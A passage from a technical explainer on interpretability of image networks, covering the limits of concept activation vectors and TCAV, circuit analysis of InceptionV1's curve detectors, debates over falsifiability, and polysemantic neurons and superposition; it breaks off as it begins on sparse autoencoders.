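The results for level 1 were less expected. Microaneurysms, which are typical of that level, had a high score, but so did a group of signs called HMA, which appear more often at level 2. The network also tended to grade level 1 cases as level 2, so its sensitivity to HMA is a plausible explanation for the error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues did not test whether this change would remove the error, and a positive derivative alone does not prove a cause. The case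 still illustrates how an expert can use a score to decide what to investigate.

### Dependence on the example pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a concept's CAV can change greatly with the choice of example pictures. For each of 32 concepts labelled in both ADE20k and Pascal, two of the collections in Broden, they trained one CAV from each collection in the same scene classifier. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.078, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in a layer with hundreds of units would also have a similarity close to 0.

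The researchers had chosen concepts that were reasonably easy to learn, and the classifiers had an average AUC above 85%. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 50%. Very different directions can evidently separate the same concept well, so high accuracy does not guarantee that a vector is the right one. The directions may differ partly because the collections contain different scenes. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few suitable labelled collections exist.

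They also question whether the usual concepts are simple enough to serve as explanations. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be easier to detect than bathrooms. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on a network's features and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts are meant to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and "bathtub" (11.1%).

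A weak signal about toilets could still contribute to the network's bathroom score along with many other signals, and small or partly hidden objects are hard to detect in any case. But a concept that a linear classifier can barely detect gives a poor CAV, so the advice to use only easily learned concepts is still sound for TCAV.

### Overlapping concepts

It is hard to know which concepts a network should use to classify photographs, so Nicolson and colleagues made a dataset called Elements. Each computer-generated picture in it contains four shapes of various colours and textures. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", which means the correct concepts are known.

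In one version of the dataset, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. In another, only triangles could be red, and the two vectors became slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were almost as similar as repeated vectors for a single concept. Because of this overlap, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles" when only triangles could be red, although the class has nothing to do with colour.

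Nicolson and colleagues consider that score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably did not use colour. That argument is not quite conclusive, because red guarantees a triangle in this dataset, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. Either way, a user cannot tell from the score alone whether the network uses red or whether the "red" vector is partly a "triangle" vector.

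The same problem occurs in photographs, such as the celebrity portraits in CelebA, where beards and neckties often appear together and their CAVs point in similar directions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes adjusting the vectors after training, with a penalty for pairs that are not at right angles and a constraint to keep each vector faithful to its concept. The adjusted vectors were better at adding or removing one concept without affecting the other. This can work for beards and neckties because some pictures show one without the other, but if red and triangle always appear together, the pictures contain no information that could separate them.

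### Layers and positions

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its results can differ between layers. In the Elements dataset, "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although the classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens with a consistency score, which is 1 if every layer puts a concept on the same side of the random baseline and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases were evenly split, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that one layer puts the concept on the opposite side of the baseline from the other three.

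They also proved that such differences are hard to avoid. Two vectors at different layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function whose output repeats exactly each time the first vector is added. A ReLU does not meet this condition, because adding 2 to its input raises its output by 2 if the input was 1, but only by 1 if the input was −1. The researchers suspect that vectors at different layers capture different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

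*GCAV* (2025) instead merges the vectors from all layers into one. It compresses each layer's vectors, trains a model to align the compressed versions, and combines them with learned weights. A single vector is more convenient, but if the layers hold different aspects of a concept, merging their vectors hides some of what the network does.

Since a CAV weights each position separately, it can also depend on where the concept appears. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the vector's largest weights were on the left too. Nicolson and colleagues used this to test a class defined as "striped triangles on the left". Vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often did not differ from random. A user who wants a general "striped" vector should check where its weights are largest and vary the positions of the stripes in the example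 pictures.

### When plausible scores are unreliable

Nicolson and colleagues tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma. They trained CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, with 70 pictures per concept. The classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set contained random skin pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it contained pictures labelled as lacking the sign.

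The researchers concluded that neither group of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores looked reasonable. Irregular signs had high scores for malignant cases, as a doctor would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. But among the more accurate vectors, those for opposite signs were often the most similar. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with the vector for "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two classifiers used the same set of pictures without the sign, so both vectors mostly pointed away from that set.

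This is probably the most worrying result for TCAV in practice. A user who looked only at the scores, the significance test and the agreement between layers would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Comparing the vectors for related concepts revealed it, and this check takes little extra work.

### Classifiers and concept directions

Even with good example pictures, a classifier may find the wrong direction, because it is trained to separate the two sets, not to describe how they differ. Suppose the clusters in the earlier example were not round, and the first number had four times the variance of the second within each cluster, for reasons unrelated to stripes. For bell-shaped clusters, the best linear classifier divides the difference in each number by that number's variance, which turns (3, 4) into (3/4, 4). Scaled to length 1, the CAV is now about (0.18, 0.98). Image B's sensitivity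 drops from 0.4 to about −0.61, and the TCAV score drops from 2/3 to 1/3, although the network and the average effect of stripes are unchanged.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV to avoid this. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, they predict the activations from the label. When the label is simply yes or no, the solution is the difference between the two averages:

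*v* ∝ (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).

In the example this is (3, 4) whatever the shape of the clusters, so the CAV remains (0.6, 0.8).

The researchers compared the two kinds of vector by adding artificial concepts to pictures, such as timestamps on photographs of skin, and recording how the activations changed. Pattern-based vectors were closer to the true change at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, in each of three datasets. The classifier's vectors separated the pictures better, as expected.

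They then computed TCAV scores for networks trained on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds. Each class had one defining part, such as a type of wing, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pattern-based vectors gave the strongest possible TCAV result in all three networks tested. Classifier-based vectors did so in ResNet-18 but gave weaker results in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

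A more accurate direction also helps when someone wants to remove a concept's influence. Pahde and colleagues retrained a VGG-16 skin classifier to ignore timestamps. Before retraining, 62% of the importance that a saliency method assigned to pixels fell on the timestamp. Retraining with a common type of classifier-based vector reduced this share to 55%, and using the pattern-based vector reduced it to 26%. Accuracy on clean pictures sometimes fell as well. In ResNet-18, it dropped from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to 82% with the classifier-based one.

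Averages also take little computation. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the pictures from the average of the concept pictures, which gives the same direction as the pattern-based CAV but a different length. When used for TCAV, it led to conclusions similar to those of the original method. Neither version solves the problem of overlapping concepts. If most of the bearded men in the example pictures wear neckties, the difference between the averages will also reflect neckties.

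### Variation between runs

The random photographs are a further source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe how a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under mild conditions, a CAV's variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random photographs, and found the same in experiments with images, text and tabular data. In most settings, though, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew.

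This happens because some images have a sensitivity close to zero. In the worked example, image B's sensitivity changes from positive to negative if the CAV turns by just over 10 degrees, which moves the score from 2/3 to 1/3. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, any turn makes it positive or negative, so its sign is random even when the CAV is very precise. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs.

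Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. Each smaller run uses fewer photographs, so its vector is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an image's sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one run uses all the photographs. It will be positive about 98% of the time. If four runs share the photographs, the standard deviation in each doubles, and the sensitivity will be positive only 84% of the time.

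They propose using all the photographs for one vector and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

score = average of Φ(*S*(*x*)/τ(*x*)),

where τ(*x*) is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity due to noise in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If image B's sensitivity of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.4, it contributes Φ(1) = 0.84 instead of 1. An image with no sensitivity contributes 0.5. Under the paper's assumptions, each contribution is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A version tuned to give the same average as several separate runs has about a third less variance.

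The two recommendations are compatible because Wenkmann and Garreau considered only the original yes-or-no score. Anyone who keeps that score should still average several runs, unless they are willing to change it and use a single, more precise vector. Both approaches reduce only sampling error. Vectors for "ceiling" from ADE20k and from Pascal could each give a perfectly repeatable score, and the two scores could still differ.

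## How circuit analysis reads a network's weights

Circuit analysis starts with the network's neurons instead of a labelled or illustrated concept. An investigator works out what a neuron responds to, then reads the weights connecting it to earlier neurons to see how that response arises. This takes much more human effort per neuron than computing a score, but it can explain the computation in enough detail that someone could write the weights by hand and check whether they work.

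### The three claims

Olah and colleagues put the three claims behind *Zoom In* as follows:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

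In practice, a feature is often a single neuron, though another direction may be more useful where a neuron is polysemantic (responds to several unrelated things). A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. The researchers deliberately stated their claims in a strong form, and they compare them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern cell theory, and the third turned out to be badly wrong.

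Universality had the weakest evidence, which Olah and colleagues called anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on Places365 as well as ImageNet. A proper test would characterise a feature in several networks and then check that the same pattern of weights produces it in each. Finding neurons with correlated activations in two networks would not be enough, they thought, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would be correlated on most photographs even though they are different features.

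Circuit analysis could still work if this claim is false, but its results would be less useful. If features recur across networks, researchers can catalogue them, much like elements in a periodic table, and reuse the catalogue. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few important networks and study each one from the beginning.

Olah and colleagues also hoped that features found in artificial networks, such as high-low frequency detectors, might turn up in brains. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their patch of the image and blurry areas on the other, which helps detect an object's edge when the background is out of focus. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes newly discovered brain cells that respond to two-part patches, with each part tuned to a different level of detail. The resemblance is encouraging but incomplete, because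 in these cells one part responds to textures and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, unlike in the artificial detectors.

### What the curve detectors respond to

Researchers broadly agree that early layers detect edges, but many doubt that later neurons detect things like ears or faces. Curves fall between edges and these later features, so the team at OpenAI chose curve detectors as a test case. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the detectors are close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the input.

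The team focused on ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. The team gathered seven kinds of evidence, four from the neurons' responses and three from the weights.

They began with feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the program for producing different kinds of image. Because the program adds only what raises the activation, this supports the view that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies curves in photographs. Researchers disagree about how well such images represent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, which is one reason for the other six kinds of evidence.

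#### Photographs

The team then looked at responses to ImageNet photographs, mostly for one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b). Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The team sampled images at every level of activation, whereas many studies look only at the images that activate a neuron most. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

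Many of the top images for neuron 3b:379 were clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 to find how much each one contributed. They then visualized the contributing neurons together. The contributions came from the curves in the images, which is evidence against 3b:379 being a clock detector.

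One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with an opposing orientation. These groups separated cleanly by activation, and the images that strongly activated 3b:379 almost always showed a curve.

Strong activations are so rare, however, that they barely show up on a plot of how often each activation value occurs. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. Suppose that, out of 1,000 image patches, 890 give an activation of 0, 100 give 20 and 10 give 300. The 100 weak activations total 2,000 and the 10 strong ones 3,000, so 1% of the patches supply 60% of the sum. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of 3b:379's expected activation.

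That leaves 45% from images the labeller had placed in the other two groups. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When the team visualized the contributions, many of the "unrelated" images seemed to contain faint curves, and they suggested that the neuron detects curves in these images better than a person does. They may be right, but this is hard to test because the visualization is built from earlier neurons that respond to lines and curves, so it would tend to show curves in any case. The neuron also fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves, and the team did not publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors could dominate it.

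Even so, this test is more demanding than the one a network dissection label usually gets. It covers a unit's whole range of activations, including negative values, while dissection keeps only the strongest.

#### Drawings and rotations

Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the team also drew their own, varying the orientation and radius. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average in the dataset. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii and partially to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles and gradually rounded them off. The neurons responded more strongly as the corners became rounder.

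The drawings also showed that the neurons detect curves, but not very robustly. Some changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations.

The fourth kind of evidence came from rotating photographs that excite one of the detectors. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to fire. Olah and colleagues concluded that the family covers the full 360 degrees, but detailed measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps, which were not apparent from individual neurons. The original work was evidently right about the neurons it studied but missed part of the family.

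The curve study covered ten neurons, about 0.1% of InceptionV1's total, and took months instead of the week the team first expected. The team also said that they had understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, and that a feature visualization and some dataset examples are usually enough to find a neuron's main function. If so, the method is faster than the curve study suggests. But the months of checking confirmed a first impression of a fairly simple feature, and first impressions may be less reliable for neurons that are harder to describe.

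### How the weights build a curve

The other three kinds of evidence come from circuits: how earlier neurons produce a curve detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can write a working replacement.

Rohin Shah, summarising the project in the Alignment Newsletter, describes how the detectors develop from Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. These filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b combine these lines and early curves. At each stage, the positive weights follow the outline of the shape that the later neuron detects.

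In the last step, a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. Here is a toy version for a neuron that detects arches (curves like the top of a circle). It shows the weights from an early arch detector:

```
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0
 2   0  -1   0   2
 0  -1  -1  -1   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive weights form an arch. Suppose a large arch in the image lines up with them, and the early detector has an activation of 1 at those five positions and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. With a bias of −4, the full detector's activation is 7. A straight line along the second row might activate the early detector only slightly, at 0.4 in each position. The weights in that row add up to 7, so the weighted sum is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Adding the bias gives −1.2, which the ReLU sets to 0.

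The negative weights help distinguish a single large arch from a texture of many small ones. If the texture excites the early detector at all 25 positions, the negative weights reduce the sum from 11 to 7, and the activation is only 3.

The real weights have the same general form. An early detector with a similar orientation has positive weights along the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. If its orientation is slightly different, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. An early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights all along the curve. The team also found that the early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not. The negative weights probably help to explain this difference.

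These grids simplify the network a little. InceptionV1 first reduces the earlier layer to fewer channels and then applies the 5 by 5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between them. They also do not understand the role of many smaller weights, though they saw no sign of a second kind of input that would make the neurons fire.

The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve detector. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and because of it, someone who understands one detector largely understands the others. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and Shah estimates that symmetries like this one reduce what must be explained by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of around 1,000. He also wondered whether equivariance is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or is special to vision. The answer affects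 how far the success with curves would carry over to other networks.

In the next layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors in the way their shapes would suggest. Some neurons there are harder to name. For example, 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team accepted that whether to call such a neuron a curve detector or a cup detector is partly subjective.

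### A hand-written replacement

The last and most unusual kind of evidence comes from *Curve Circuits*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of curve detectors from scratch, based on what they had learned. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that the replacement included hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights. One of the researchers chose the values without looking at the trained network's weights.

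Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors on drawn curves and found that the hand-written neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Shah notes, however, that the hand-written neurons lacked the trained neurons' robustness to colours and textures. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that inserting the hand-written neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. His open questions include how much of the performance a better version could recover and whether it could handle colour.

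The replacement is strong evidence that the procedure the researchers described is enough to detect curves. It does not prove that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure, because different weights can produce similar responses. The evidence that it does comes from the trained weights, which build curves from smaller curves in the same arrangement. Together, the two results leave little doubt about the main part of the algorithm. The differences in colour and texture show that the description is incomplete, and the many small weights may be part of what is missing.

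### The dog-head circuit

Curve detectors are fairly simple, so Olah and colleagues also described a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of these layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons combine the two pathways and respond to heads facing either way.

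The positions of the weights fit this account. For instance, a head excites a neuron that detects a head with a neck only when the head is on the correct side. The researchers were surprised that training had found something more orderly than a cruder method the network could have used, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also note that some more direct connections bypass the two pathways, so parts of a head can affect the later detectors without going through this circuit.

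If this account is correct, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector should cause mistakes on right-facing animals in particular. Olah reports that removing it did make the network misclassify these animals. This test is simpler than the work on curves, but it shows how removing a neuron affects the network's final output, whereas most of the evidence about curves concerns the neurons themselves.

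*Zoom In* also describes a circuit that combines wheels and windows into a car detector. The next layer then spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things. Features spread out like this are much harder to read from the weights.

### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues think the field lacks agreement on how to judge interpretability research. Deep learning researchers often want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers often prefer user studies. Olah and colleagues argue that both approaches tend to measure whether a method is useful, when they should test whether its findings are true. They propose studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that experiments could prove false.

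Reliable claims about a whole network are very hard to make, which may be why researchers seldom take this approach. They are easier to make about a small circuit. In the toy arch detector, for example, setting the two outermost positive weights to zero must lower the response to the arch from 7 to 3. Anyone can calculate this in advance and then check it. Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, claims about a network's overall behaviour could be broken down into many small claims like this. Nobody had done that for a whole network, and Olah said in his talk that no one understood any non-trivial network.

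There is good reason to judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it is useful. User studies can show that people like an explanation, or feel confident about it, when it is wrong, as with the saliency maps in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. But the standard Olah and colleagues propose is only as good as the tests researchers carry out, because a claim that they could disprove by editing weights gains little support until someone makes the edits.

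### Intuition and selected examples

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, agree that findings should be falsifiable but cite *Zoom In* among the work that worries them. They argue that the field relies too much on intuition, and that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it is inaccurate. Researchers who judge pictures by eye can also pick the ones that fit their expectations, even without meaning to. They advise being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

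Intuition can fail in systems with many dimensions, as the bell curve shows. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre, but in a high-dimensional version, almost all of them lie in a thin shell at a distance from the centre, like the surface of a soap bubble. Impressions of a single neuron could be just as misleading about a layer with hundreds of neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos identify three assumptions that pictures of neurons encourage. The first is that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, which the curve study tested thoroughly with photographs at all levels of activation and hundreds of blind labels. The second is that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of what the network does. The study of later neurons supports this for curves, though less directly. The third is that the neuron is typical of the network, which studying ten curve detectors cannot establish.

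They also use curves to show what a strong hypothesis, one that an experiment could prove wrong, would look like. If the network depends on individual curve neurons, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be larger for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. If it depends more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction that spans several neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons. The seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors establish what the neurons respond to and how the weights produce that response. They do not include this test, so they don't show how much the network needs those neurons.

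The choice of circuits raises a similar problem. Two layers with 300 neurons each have 90,000 pairs of neurons between them. If one pair in 10,000 had weights that looked meaningful by chance, an investigator would have nine seemingly good examples to publish. Critics who want interpretability to produce tools for engineers have raised this objection to *Zoom In*, which presents selected circuits without correcting for how many there were to choose from. They add that typical feature visualizations from deep layers are much harder to interpret than the ones in well-known articles. But even these critics accept that the curve study was thorough enough to leave little doubt.

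Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, reply that some patterns are convincing even when hand-picked. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, their structure was too complex to be noise or a flaw in the lens, no matter how many uninteresting things he had looked at first. They call this the "signal of structure" and give the weights between curve detectors as an example. Saliency maps do not qualify, because much of their structure comes from the photograph rather than the network.

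For curves, this reply is persuasive. The weights contain no photograph that could supply the pattern, and the same arrangement appears across the whole family, rotated to match each neuron's preferred orientation. Chance might produce one such grid, but it is very unlikely to produce the whole series. The reply does not address whether such patterns are typical, though, since a real pattern can still be rare. To support their claim that most neurons, or in some cases other directions, are understandable, Olah and colleagues would need a random sample of neurons, including the ones that make poor illustrations.

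Olah and Jermyn also object to the idea that numbers are automatically more rigorous. A precise measurement is of little use if it does not track the property the researcher cares about, and they describe a case in their own work where summary statistics looked promising until they inspected the features directly. The plausible but unreliable TCAV scores that Nicolson and colleagues found for a melanoma network are another example. But Olah and Jermyn concede that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research. In the curve study, researchers found the pattern by looking and then measured it in several independent ways, which suggests that the two approaches can be combined.

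Another objection is that curve detection is too easy a problem. People already know what a curve is and can guess how a program might find one, whereas engineers use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Success with curves may therefore be weak evidence that the method can explain a network's more obscure computations. The high-low frequency detectors partly answer this objection because the researchers had not expected them and could still explain them with the same methods, but they are also simple features in early layers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field on the grounds that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques, but it also urges researchers to work on problems that matter in practice, not only on toy ones.

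## Whether single neurons are the right things to label

Network dissection labels individual units, and the curve detector study also started from single neurons. Both choices make most sense if units are more meaningful than other directions in the layer. Concept activation vectors do not depend on that assumption, so the dispute over single neurons does not separate concept-based methods from circuit analysis.

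### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for interpretable units. The first is that most directions in a layer match some concept, so the units are not special. The second is that few directions match any concept, and training aligns concepts with individual units. They treated the first as the default because earlier research had found random combinations of units to be as meaningful as the units themselves.

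To test it, they took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced them with 256 random combinations of those units. The combinations came from a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates the space of activations without stretching it. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output and *g* is the rest of the network, the rotated layer gives *r* = *Q* *f*(*x*), and a modified later network *g*′ first undoes the rotation:

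*g*′(*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q* *f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

The rotated network therefore gives the same answer for every image. Suppose a layer has one unit for lamps and one for beds, and *Q* rotates it by 45 degrees. The new units are 0.71 × (lamp − bed) and 0.71 × (lamp + bed). A lamp that gave activations of (10, 0) now gives (7.1, 7.1), and a bed that gave (0, 10) gives (−7.1, 7.1). The rotation loses no information, but the second new unit responds equally to lamps and beds.

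The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations caused a smaller drop, which grew with the size of the rotation. In their extended paper, Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in both networks they tested. If most directions matched a concept, rotating the layer would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) supports this result without concept labels. It compares copies of a small ResNet trained from different random starting weights. The copies matched each other better unit by unit than along rotated axes, so training seems to favour similar axes each time.

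The ReLU is a likely reason that features sometimes align with single neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that in a purely linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation, so a neuron could represent anything without changing the output. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and stress that it encourages features to align with units but does not guarantee it.

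### Single units against fitted combinations

The rotation experiment shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, which is a weak test. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction of length 1 typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so it mixes nearly everything the layer detects. Suppose the layer's best directions each combined four units equally. Each of those four units would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the best direction, compared with about 1/16 for a typical random direction. Units would then do much better than random directions but still worse than the best ones. Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to align with several units together, but set out to measure only how well single units match.

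Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether combinations of units match concepts better than single units do. They mostly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with the same Broden pictures as network dissection. For each of 682 concepts with marked regions, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer. A pixel counted as part of the concept if the weights of the units strongly active there added up to more than zero. They compared the resulting region with the one from the best single unit on held-out pictures.

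On average, combinations of units did better than the best single unit at every layer, by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels and five to six in self-supervised ones. The original dissection study found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, and this result suggests that this is partly because those networks spread concepts over more units. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of concepts when marking regions, and for 88.1% when deciding whether a picture contained the concept. It did worse mostly on very small objects or concepts with few training pictures, where the learned weights fitted the examples too closely.

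Combinations marked regions best when they used only part of the layer, about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Single units also missed many ordinary examples. The best dog unit, for instance, had no overlap with the dog in many pictures, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

The region test scores each concept only on pictures that contain it, so it doesn't penalize combinations that also activate on other pictures. The yes-or-no test does include pictures without the concept, and combinations did better than single units there too. But neither test shows that the network uses the fitted combination. The yes-or-no test also can't show whether units are special, because the fitted weights could rotate with the layer and give the same answers. The two studies' findings, that units are unusually good directions and that most concepts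 need several of them, are therefore compatible.

### Neurons with several meanings

A unit can also respond to more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi found a unit whose best matches included the bodies of sheep, horses and cows. "Animal torso" would describe it well, so the only problem in this case is that the labels are too narrow.

Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces separate images of whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which makes it harder to explain the neuron's responses by a shared property, such as a pair of round shiny things.

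Olah and colleagues think such polysemantic neurons arise because a network has more features to store than neurons to store them in. Their main example is the wheels-and-windows car detector in layer mixed4c, whose feature the next layer spreads across neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network already had a clean car neuron, so the mixing can't be due to an inability to tell cars from dogs. They suggest that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place. They call this kind of mixing superposition.

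#### Three features in two units

The smallest interesting case has three features, for dogs, cars and lamps, and only two units. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is to put their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Lamp | −1 | 0 |

The next layer detects a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's row and adding the results. A dog alone gives activations of (0.5, 0.87). The dog sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1, and the sums for car and lamp are both −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, leaving the correct output of 1 for dog and 0 for car and lamp.

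A dog and a car together give (1, 0), and each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. When all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and none of the features can be detected. If each feature appears independently 5% of the time, two or more appear together in only 0.7% of cases. If each appears half the time, two or more appear together in half of all cases, which makes the arrangement useless.

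Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store and recover features in this way, and the networks learned such arrangements themselves. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only two features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network with no ReLU never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot remove the interference.

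Suppose someone labels the two units with network dissection. Unit A responds equally to dogs and cars. If dogs and cars cover equal areas and the unit's mask covers both exactly, its IoU is 0.5 for each. That is far above the method's cutoff of 0.04, so the unit gets the label "dog" or "car", depending on tiny differences in IoU. Unit B gets "dog". No unit gets "lamp", because lamps only lower unit A's activation, even though the layer stores lamps just as well as dogs.

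Someone reading the weights would make a different mistake. Suppose both units have the label "dog". The lamp detector in the next layer has a weight of −1 from unit A and 0 from unit B, so it looks like a detector for the absence of dogs. The car detector has weights of 0.5 and −0.87, so it seems to be excited by one dog unit and inhibited by the other. Knowing that unit A has two meanings helps little, because it has the same weight, 0.5, to the dog detector and to the car detector. An investigator who works with the three directions in the table instead of the two units avoids both mistakes.

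A real network does not come with such a table, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. The car neuron is good evidence, though only one example, that something similar happens in InceptionV1.

### Finding directions without labels

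A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the missing table from activations alone. It rewrites an activation vector *a* as

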